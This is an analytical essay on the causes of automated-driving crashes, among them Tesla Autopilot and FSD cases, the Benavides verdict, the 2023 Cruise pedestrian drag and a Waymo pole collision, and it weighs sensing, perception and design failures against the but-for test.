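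Both cars had a radar, which should have received strong echoes from something as large as a trailer. But a trailer crossing at right angles has almost no speed of its own towards or away from the car, so its echoes are much like those of a stationary object. Car radars of that generation also measured height poorly, so a trailer across the road could look like a bridge or an overhead sign. Makers programmed their software to ignore many such echoes so that cars would not brake for every bridge. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave this explanation after the Williston crash.

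Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot on both highways, even though they had junctions where traffic could cross and the software could not recognise crossing traffic. The design might have been acceptable if Tesla had restricted Autopilot to motorways or if the software had recognised crossing traffic. In ISO's terms, this mismatch between the software and the roads is an insufficiency of specification, and the crossing trailer was the triggering condition.

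After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from a later case. Tesla maintains that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when it is appropriate to use the system.

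The NTSB blamed the truck driver and the inattentive car driver in both crashes. In its 2020 report on Delray Beach, it added that Tesla had failed to limit where drivers could use Autopilot and that NHTSA had no method of checking such safeguards. A restriction would certainly have kept Autopilot off at Delray Beach, but it is less certain that Banner would then have seen the truck. He had used the system for only about 10 seconds on that stretch, so if he relied on it too much, the habit probably came from earlier drives.

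### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions had reduced visibility. In one crash, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, and one report alleged an injury (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*).

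By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The investigation focuses mainly on Tesla's *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

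Tesla started work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Its own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. This is weak evidence that the update would have prevented even those three, because an earlier warning prevents a crash only if the driver reacts in time, and "affected" could mean a slightly slower impact. Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think the update would have helped in the other six.

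On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the preliminary investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA is now examining six more incidents and has raised concerns about both the original and the updated software. It did not yet know which cars had received the update. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that this stage often comes just before a recall, but Digital Trends still described the investigation as open in October 2026.

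The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data kept it from identifying every relevant crash, so the true number may be higher. Comparing FSD with human drivers would also require knowing how far each had driven into low sun or through fog, since people crash in those conditions too.

### Sensing or perception?

When a camera faces a low sun, the car ahead may disappear into a white patch in the image. This is a sensing failure if the pixels for both the car and the sky reached their maximum value, because no software can then tell the two apart from that frame. If the raw values still differed slightly, the camera recorded the difference and the failure happened in later processing.

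In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it said eliminated the problem of glare. If software working from the raw light measurements can detect a vehicle that the older software missed, the older cars' cameras were recording useful information that their software discarded. Some of the glare crashes would then be perception failures, and new sensors would not be the only remedy.

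To find out whether the camera data contained enough information to detect the vehicle, investigators would need the raw data from each crash, not just compressed video. They could run several detectors on it, including newer ones, and ask people to look for the vehicle after adjusting the contrast. If a detector or a person found the vehicle, the information was present, as Uber's replay showed for the Tempe crash. Not finding it would be weaker evidence that the information was missing, since a better detector might still succeed. Investigators would also need to check earlier frames. If FSD had detected the vehicle two seconds before and then lost it in the glare, it could have slowed down because the vehicle was probably still there.

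NHTSA's summaries contain no such analysis. The phrase "lost track of or never detected" describes what the software reported and fits either type of failure.

The warning system needs a separate diagnosis. A blinded camera may capture no information about the road, but a white or blurred image is good evidence that the camera is blinded. A car can therefore have a sensing failure, because the camera doesn't capture the vehicle ahead, and also a perception failure, because the software doesn't recognise that the camera is blinded. The perception failure deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the car can respond to a blinded camera without seeing through the glare, by warning the driver early enough or slowing down.

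Speed can also cause a crash even when perception works. At 70 mph, with half a second's delay before braking and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 86 metres to stop. If fog hides a stationary vehicle until it is 50 metres away, even perfect perception will not prevent the collision. At 50 mph the car needs about 47 metres and stops in time. If the system had correctly estimated the visibility and kept driving at 70 mph, investigators should examine its objective as well as its cameras.

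### Would radar or lidar have prevented these crashes?

Tesla's critics say that relying on cameras alone leaves its cars, in Jalopnik's words, "essentially blind" in such conditions. Musk once made a similar argument for radar, saying that it could see through fog, rain, snow and dust and gave the car "superhuman sensors", according to the court's order in Florida. In September 2016 he said that radar would let a Tesla brake for anything large and dense, even if the cameras could not identify it.

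The Delray Beach crash is strong evidence against that last claim, because Banner's car had radar and still drove under a trailer. Both cars in the trailer crashes had radar, so a but-for test that adds it changes nothing. Lidar would have been more useful, since it measures shape and height and can distinguish the side of a trailer from an overhead sign. But it would have prevented the crashes only if Tesla had also programmed the cars to brake for crossing traffic.

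The case for radar is stronger in the crashes NHTSA is investigating. Sunlight does not blind radar, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. Car radar is also best at following a moving vehicle in the same lane. It is less reliable at detecting a stopped vehicle, for the same reason as with the trailers. Pedestrians return a weaker echo, although radar was the first sensor to detect Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Lidar generally works well in low sun because it supplies its own light, but fog and dust scatter its laser pulses, so it would help less in those conditions than many critics suggest.

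Musk later argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras do not, the software must choose which to rely on, and a wrong choice can cause a crash or make the car brake unnecessarily. The trailer crashes show that this difficulty is real, since the software had to ignore many radar echoes because it could not distinguish the ones that mattered. But this does not mean that removing the radar is safer. When radar and cameras disagree in fog, the disagreement is a good reason to slow down, and a car with only cameras lacks that warning.

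A fair test would take recordings of the crashes, add the signals that a specified radar or lidar would have produced, and run them through software designed to use both the recordings and the added signals. It would also count how often the same software braked unnecessarily on ordinary drives. Until someone publishes such a test, it seems likely that radar would have prevented some of the crashes with a vehicle ahead, but there is little support for the claim that it would have prevented all nine.

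### Benavides v. Tesla

In one crash, the car did detect what it hit. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road and raised the speed to 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

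According to the court's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not brake or sound an alert. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a warning on the screen.

This looks like an objective failure, but Tesla (2025) disputed that reading in its request to overturn the verdict. It said the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and was not connected to the brakes. According to Tesla, the working emergency system responded only to vehicles ahead in the same lane, because braking for objects beside the road would have caused dangerous false alarms. On Tesla's account, one part of the car had an adequate description of the scene, but the part that could brake had no rule for using it.

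Tesla then applied the but-for test to each defect the plaintiffs alleged. It argued that McGee could have dropped his phone and run the stop sign without Autopilot, that his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have stopped by itself in those conditions. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded some of this before the trial. Mary Cummings accepted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have been holding his phone without Autopilot. Alan Moore said he had never firmly concluded that the automatic brakes should have worked.

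The plaintiffs have two better arguments. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he often got round this by parking briefly and starting again. Cummings thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended his access before the crash. If he had been steering himself, he might not have reached for the phone, although nobody can test this.

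The other argument is that a warning could have prevented the crash. McGee told police that he braked the moment he sat up. If he had needed 1.5 seconds to react to an alarm and had then braked at 7 metres per second squared, an alarm about 3.5 seconds before the impact would have been enough. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning had a range of up to 160 metres, or nearly 6 seconds at his speed. Tesla's objection about false alarms still applies, but a false warning is much less dangerous than unnecessary braking.

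The trial covered only two claims, defective design and failure to warn (Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025)). On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters (2025)). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

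Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in a brief on 9 July (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the judgment (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

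### Why 33 per cent is not a causal share

Florida courts normally use the but-for test, with a narrow exception for independent causes that would each have been enough alone (Casemine). The exception does not apply here because the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design and McGee's inattention worked together. To hold Tesla liable, the jury therefore had to accept that the crash would not have happened without a defect or an inadequate warning. It also would not have happened if McGee had watched the road. Because both causes were necessary, the verdict should not be read as a finding that Tesla caused a third of the crash. On the scale that *AUDITA* proposes, each cause would receive a degree of one, so the two would add up to 200 per cent.

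The 33 per cent figure also cannot be the probability that a better design would have prevented the crash. Tesla's motion cites the Florida rule that a plaintiff loses if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced. If the jurors had thought the probability was only 33 per cent, they should have found for Tesla.

The percentages instead compare how much the jurors blamed each party. Jurors can consider how reckless McGee was, what Tesla knew about drivers like him and how easily either could have acted differently. The percentages must also add up to 100 across the parties the jury considers, so Tesla's figure might have been lower if the jury had also assigned a share to whoever designed the junction, even if the crash had happened in exactly the same way.

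The effect of the 67 per cent figure depends on who is suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would recover nothing from Tesla, even if the same defect had contributed just as much to the crash.

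## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco injured a woman twice within nine seconds, and the two injuries had different causes. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, and had nobody on board. A Nissan with a human driver in the next lane had just hit the woman and thrown her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran into her and stopped with her underneath, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries, and the driver of the Nissan fled.

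Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released together. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and disputed some of Exponent's conclusions.

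The woman was crossing 5th Street on the far side of its junction with Market Street, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The two cars had just set off side by side on a green light. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
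| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| 0.23 | | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
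| 1.83 | | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | The ADS registers a wheel problem and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

### The first impact

The ADS had been tracking the woman for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, and had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. It forecast that she would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating while she crossed in front of it. The forecast was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

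Exponent found that by then the ADS's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The ADS checked only whether either of them would cross its path. It did not consider that the Nissan might hit her, or where she might end up if it did. The car moved slightly to the right within its lane and continued to speed up. Exponent lists the ADS's failure to anticipate the collision as a contributing factor. This was an unusual prediction failure, because the separate forecasts were good enough to reveal the danger.

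The ADS's perception then failed. Within a second after the Nissan hit the woman, the ADS began to lose track of her, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. It braked because it had detected that something was in the space ahead. Cruise had sensibly programmed it to treat an unidentified object as a possible person, but the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact.

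Cruise said that the car had reacted "within 460 milliseconds, faster than most human drivers", and had braked aggressively (Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023)). Exponent's timeline gives about 530 milliseconds between the pedestrian landing in the lane and the command to brake. Both times are quick by human standards, but nearly all of the hard braking came after the car had hit her.

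Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if the ADS had requested full braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the lane at that same moment, so an ADS that waited for her to land would have had to respond instantly. Koopman points out that the laws of physics allowed the car to stop, but no real system could meet that standard. A somewhat faster reaction would still have reduced the impact speed. Exponent did not calculate by how much, but its figures imply that requesting full braking half a second before contact would have cut the speed to about 13 mph.

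### Could a human driver have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the collision. It considered three moments when a driver might have recognised the danger: when the Nissan hit the woman, when she came off it and when she landed. For the first two it assumed a reaction time of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, which is typical for an unexpected hazard at night. For the third it assumed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, which is typical for a hazard the driver expects. It then added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking.

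On those figures, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact would have needed at least 3.1 seconds and had only 2.9. But this calculation seems to contain the same mistake as the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, because the driver did not need to finish braking within the 2.9 seconds. Exponent calculated that braking had to begin 0.78 seconds before contact, which left about 2.1 seconds to react. The fastest driver in Exponent's range would have stopped just in time.

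Most drivers in that range would still have hit her, so the conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin than Exponent suggests. The conclusion is much more certain for the two later moments. A driver who first noticed the danger when she came off the Nissan would have had about 0.4 seconds to react.

The result depends more on when the driver should have noticed something wrong. The woman was standing in the Nissan's lane 4.7 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and the Nissan was not slowing down. A driver who saw and understood this would have had nearly 4 seconds to begin braking. Exponent accepts that some reasonable drivers would have responded to the Nissan's impact, while others might have missed it because of glare, the car's windscreen pillar or surprise. It took its reaction times from published research rather than a formal reference-driver model, and it does not estimate how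 many drivers would have responded. The conclusion "probably not avoidable" therefore applies to a driver who was paying attention to their own lane, and one who was worried about the woman in the next lane might well have stopped.

### Koopman's objections

Koopman argues that Exponent keeps changing what it compares the car with. When the car accelerates towards a person in a crosswalk, Exponent accepts this because the software had predicted a clear lane, as though the car were an exceptionally capable driver. When the software fails to foresee the Nissan's collision or loses track of the woman, Exponent treats the car as an immature technology with understandable limits. When the car brakes late, Exponent compares it with a human, who would have reacted even more slowly.

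The criticism is partly unfair, because Exponent also uses the human comparison where it counts against Cruise. It says an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. But it never considers whether a careful driver would have accelerated towards the woman, and Koopman is right that this matters.

Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken California law. The rule he cites requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. That wording is less strict than he suggests, and Cruise could answer that the woman was clear of the lane well before the car reached the crosswalk.

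Whether or not it was legal, the acceleration made the impact worse. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that if the car had held 13.5 mph, its speed when the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed. It would then have stopped with room to spare, even with the same delay before braking. Some of that benefit comes from timing alone, since a car that had left the lights a few seconds later would also have missed her. A stricter test changes only the car's speed and keeps it 6.55 metres from her when she landed, as it actually was. At 13.5 mph, and with the same delay, it would have hit her at about 6 mph instead of 18.6.

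Koopman's second objection is that the ADS had several warnings, any of which could have prompted it to slow down. It had tracked a pedestrian into a lane of moving traffic, where she became stuck. Then the Nissan hit her, the ADS could no longer track her reliably, and the Nissan braked hard, all within a few metres. Cruise staff described the sequence internally as an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called it an "edge case". Koopman replies that the Cruise car had reason to slow down without foreseeing a woman flying over a Nissan. If she had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back across the Cruise car's lane to the pavement, and the ADS would have had little time to react to that too.

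This is the best of his arguments about the impact, because it is ordinary for a frightened pedestrian to run back. Slowing down would have guarded against both possibilities without the car having to predict how a body moves after a collision. Slowing down can also be risky. In August 2024 Cruise recalled software that could brake unexpectedly, which raised the risk of a rear-end collision when another vehicle was following closely (Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*). But a car can respond to an uncertain danger by just easing off the accelerator, which would have made a large difference here.

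### Why the car moved again

The second harm began when the ADS misidentified which part of the car had hit her. When the ADS detects a collision, it uses the object's last tracked position to estimate whether the contact was at the front, rear or side. Just before the impact, the front of the car hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. Without an accurate track of her, the ADS classified the collision as a side impact.

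Cruise had programmed the ADS to respond differently to different collisions. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The supposed side impact instead led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of the traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, beside a bicycle lane. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the ADS did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after coming to rest.

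The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car the whole time. The ADS briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body was resisting the car's movement, and the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The ADS treated this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car about three seconds later. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's cars could otherwise travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over, so this unrelated safeguard may have kept her from being dragged another 80 feet.

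Exponent names "the inaccurate determination by the ADS that a side collision had occurred" as the root cause of this movement. It found no faulty hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. It lists the map error as a contributing factor and says that no single root cause can explain the whole incident.

Correcting either error seems to have been enough to prevent the drag, so the but-for test cannot explain why Exponent ranked one above the other. If the ADS had recognised a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. If the map had been right, the ADS would apparently have accepted the car's position and had no reason to move. Exponent probably put the side-impact error first because it came earlier and led to the wrong type of response, which is a reasonable way to organise a report.

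Wrong labels mattered a great deal in Tempe but made no difference here. When responding to a collision, the ADS treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person who is not inside a vehicle. Its response therefore already allowed for the possibility that it had hit a person, but it got the person's location wrong.

The drag therefore reflected poor priorities as well as a perception failure. The ADS wrongly located the impact at the side, but even a person struck there could easily have fallen beside or under the wheels. It had information that it had probably hit someone and no reliable track of where they were, yet it still prioritised clearing the lane over waiting.

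### The minimal risk condition

Cruise defended the pullover as an attempt to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a common industry term. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Its examples of why a trip might end include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the ADS and a human driver who does not take over when asked. California's definition also concerns a failed system or an unresponsive driver.

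In those cases pulling over makes sense, because a broken-down car is a hazard in a traffic lane and usually safer at the side of the road. After a car hits a person, though, it may be safest for the car to stay where it is. Koopman notes that the industry's definition requires only that the car be stable and stopped, which does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. The Cruise car had arguably met that definition at 1.78 seconds, but it then moved again to reach a better position.

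In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations use the more modest name "mitigated risk condition". In guidance it drafted for the regulations, the forum's working group lists stopping in the lane as an acceptable result, along with stopping on the shoulder or driving to the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation (GlobalAutoRegs, a website that publishes the group's papers).

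Regulators may still learn too little about what happens while a car is reaching this condition. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards organisation, pointed out that the draft did not require companies to report conflicts during this time (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The Cruise car was in that interval when it dragged the pedestrian. US rules already required Cruise to report the crash, but a conflict that injured nobody might go unrecorded.

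### A rule to stay still

Koopman mainly recommends that a car not move by itself after hitting what may be a person. Under one version of this rule, the car would stay still after any possible contact with a person until a human had checked the scene, usually through a remote link.

The rule would almost certainly have prevented the dragging, because it requires only that the ADS detect a collision and treat the object as a possible person, and the ADS had done both. It would have worked despite the inaccurate track, the false side impact, the wrong label on the map and the failure to recognise the woman's legs.

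Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) makes a similar counterfactual claim, that with the update the car "would have remained stationary", but does not explain how the update would have achieved this. If the new software was only better at telling a frontal impact from a side impact, another tracking error could make it fail, whereas a rule to stay still after hitting someone does not depend on the car knowing where it hit them.

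The rule has no effect if the car doesn't detect the contact, or if its software wrongly identifies it as a collision with another vehicle. The second error was a real possibility in San Francisco because the Nissan stopped right alongside. The rule also relies on the person who checks the scene.

The check would probably have worked. Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, by which time the car had already begun dragging the woman. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one operator recalled seeing her flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview that operator to confirm it. If the car had waited even ten seconds, someone with that view would have had good reason to keep it still, as emergency responders later asked.

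A human in the driver's seat could have done the same job, and Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. His argument is stronger for the dragging than for the first impact, because a safety driver can miss a pedestrian ahead, as the Tempe crash shows, but would be much less likely to miss the car running over someone.

The drawback of the rule is that cars would block roads. Robotaxis had done this often enough in San Francisco that residents and city organisations complained about them holding up traffic and delaying emergency crews, as IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reports. Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that this pressure may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. That is plausible but unproven, because Cruise removed much of the explanation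 of its pullover rules from the published version of Exponent's report.

Stopping in the lane after real collisions with pedestrians seems likely to block traffic very little. NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to avoiding pedestrians or to its cars' behaviour after a collision. Only five of them involved a collision between a Cruise car and a pedestrian (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)). If each collision had blocked a lane for an hour, the total would have been five hours across the whole fleet. In the San Francisco crash, the pullover saved no time, since the car ended up 20 feet further along the same lane and had to stay there while rescuers worked.

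False alarms would be a bigger problem. A strict rule would also stop the car after it struck a traffic cone or a piece of debris, or after a passer-by slapped the bodywork, because Cruise's software counted every unidentified small object as a possible person. Nobody has published how often that happened. Most of these stops could be short if a remote operator answered within seconds and could see all round the car. But if the connection failed or the cameras did not show what was under the car, it would be stopped for a long time, and a stationary car in a dark lane can itself cause a crash.

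The rule would also need exceptions. A car should not wait on a railway crossing, and firefighters may need it to move so that they can free someone. Draft UN guidance that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026 would require an ADS to have ways of detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road safety officials. Its examples include stopping after a collision and moving out of the way (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). An official at the scene, who can look under the car, could then decide whether it should move. With such exceptions, and a remote team that answers promptly, the rule seems well worth its drawbacks. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a distance that a large fleet could cover within months.

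### What investigators were told

Because Cruise did not disclose the drag, some officials at first knew of only one of the two harms. More than 100 employees had learned of the drag before the company met regulators on 3 October, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video its officials saw that day ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thinks it more likely that Cruise played the full video and that a poor internet connection kept officials from seeing the end. The DMV learned of the drag from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise also left the drag out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

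The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It treated the pullover manoeuvre as a separate danger that had increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" further injury. The cautious wording is reasonable, because the Nissan, the Cruise car's first impact and the drag all injured the woman within about twelve seconds, and no public report separates the injuries by cause. Koopman has no doubt that the drag made her injuries much worse. A contractor's photographs of blood along the car's path support his view but cannot show how much worse.

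Exponent worked from data and documents that Cruise supplied, and found grounds in them to criticise the company. However, outsiders cannot check some of its reasoning because of the redactions. For example, the redactions hide which way the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. If she had already turned back towards the Cruise car's lane, the car's failure to slow down would look considerably worse.

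NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road. It closed the case in January 2025, after the recall had dealt with how the cars behaved after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating. NHTSA noted that the cars had taken avoiding action in all five pedestrian collisions, but it did not rule on whether the car in this crash should have been accelerating as the woman crossed in front of it.

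## Waymo collisions with a pole and gates, and a drive into floodwater

Companies rarely publish reports as detailed as Exponent's on the Cruise crash, and when nobody is hurt, the best public evidence is often the recall report. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix, Arizona, drove into a wooden utility pole on its way to pick up a passenger. Waymo explains the crash in one paragraph of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), but the explanation is unusually exact about what had to go wrong.

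The car hit the pole at 8 mph (13 km/h) while pulling over in an alley. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) describes poles along both sides of the alley, standing at road level instead of on a kerb, and yellow stripes marking the path for vehicles.

### Four conditions for hitting a pole

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could hit a pole, or a similar permanent object, if four things were all true:

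- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the ADS would react to and avoid.

The table shows the crash and what happens when one condition at a time is false.

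| | No hard edge on the map | Low damage score | Pole in the car's path | Nothing else nearby to avoid | Could the car hit the pole? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The crash | True | True | True | True | Yes |
| Hard edge added to the map | False | True | True | True | No |
| Damage score raised | True | False | True | True | No |
| Path moved away from the pole | True | True | False | True | No |
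| Another obstacle beside the pole | True | True | True | False | No |

Four true-or-false conditions have 16 combinations. In each of the 11 missing from the table, two or more conditions are false, so the answer is also no.

Each condition therefore passes both the but-for test and the NESS test. These tests don't distinguish a serious software error from the absence of a rubbish bin that might have made the car steer clear.

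The table relies on Waymo's list of conditions being complete. Waymo wrote that a collision "could occur if" all four conditions held, which leaves open other ways of hitting a pole, and nobody has published a replay that changes one condition at a time. The row about the car's path also depends on where the car would have gone instead. Poles stood along both sides of the alley, so a car that pulled over a little further on might have hit the next one.

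### What the damage score measures

Waymo's recall report does not define the damage score. Judging by its name, it is probably an estimate of how bad it would be to hit an object. An ADS needs such an estimate because a car can safely drive over many of the things it meets on the road, such as plastic bags, and braking hard for all of them would put it at risk of being hit from behind.

*Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), a Waymo patent application from 2016, proposes a classifier that estimates whether the car can drive over an object without damage. The classifier learns from examples in which an object is labelled drivable if another vehicle drove over it, and not drivable if the vehicle slowed down or went round it. The software then compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the car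 would drive over an object that the classifier rated 95 per cent likely to be drivable.

Before running this classifier, the software in the application sets aside vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It can also exclude anything about as tall as the car's bumper or taller, so the classifier should never have to assess a telephone pole. The application is nearly eight years older than the crash and is not evidence of how the 2024 software worked. But it shows that Waymo's engineers had thought of a simple safeguard that would have protected the car from any upright pole.

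Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Planning a Trajectory of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) covers a patent application based on the same idea from Kodiak Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks. Kodiak's software gives each obstacle one label for its type and another for whether "colliding with the obstacle would constitute safe driving". If the software's confidence that a collision would be safe is high enough, the planner may accept a path that hits the obstacle.

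### Perception or objective?

The damage score is hard to classify because the perception system produces it, but it concerns the consequences of hitting the pole, which the objective normally covers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a planner multiplies a damage score between 0 and 1 by 10 and compares the result with a penalty of 2 for stopping short and blocking the alley. If the pole gets a sensible score of 0.9, the result is 9 and the car stops short. If it gets 0.1, the result is 1 and the car drives into the pole. Raising the score would prevent the crash, but so would raising the multiplier to 30, because a score of 0.1 would then give 3. So far this is the same ambiguity as with the red truck in the roundabout.

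The difference appears when a plastic bag with a correct score of 0.1 blows into the alley. With a multiplier of 30, the car stops for the bag too. If the pole and the bag have the same score, no multiplier can make the car avoid one and drive over the other. In this example the error is in the score, and the planner could only make up for it by using other information, such as the object's type or height.

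Waymo's description still fits two kinds of error. If the score is a physical estimate, like the force of an impact or the likely cost of repairs, a low value for a wooden pole is a factual mistake and the crash was a perception failure. If engineers assigned scores to types of object to control what the planner may hit, the low value was a badly set priority stored in the perception system.

The location of the faulty code is a poor guide to the cause of a crash. In the patent application, the classifier runs on another computer after the perception system has finished, whereas the recall report puts the damage score inside perception. Moving the same code from one module to the other would change the official location of the fault without changing how the car drives. Kodiak's two labels would be more useful to an investigator, who could see from a log that the software had correctly identified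 a pole and then wrongly judged it safe to hit.

### Was the map wrong?

Koopman, who also criticised Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash, argues that the old map was correct, because the whole surface of the alley is driveable except where there is a pole, and that the new road edges only work around the real problem. In his view, the ADS correctly identified the pole but treated hitting it as acceptable, and would have done the same with any other utility pole.

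Koopman speculates that the software stores something like an "OK to hit?" setting for each type of object and that somebody had set it wrongly for utility poles. He presents this as the simplest of several possibilities. His claim that the ADS recognised the pole is also an inference, because Waymo mentions the pole's score but not its label. If every pole had a low score, Waymo would have had little reason to list the score as a separate condition, unless other "pole-like" objects covered by the list had higher scores.

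Waymo began updating the map on the day of the crash and the software eight days later, and by 6 June all 672 cars had both updates. A spokesperson told Wessling that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". Waymo told NHTSA that the updated map would include a hard edge near poles to ensure that it "meets Waymo specifications" there. This suggests that the old map fell short of Waymo's own standard, which counts against Koopman's view unless Waymo wrote the standard after the crash.

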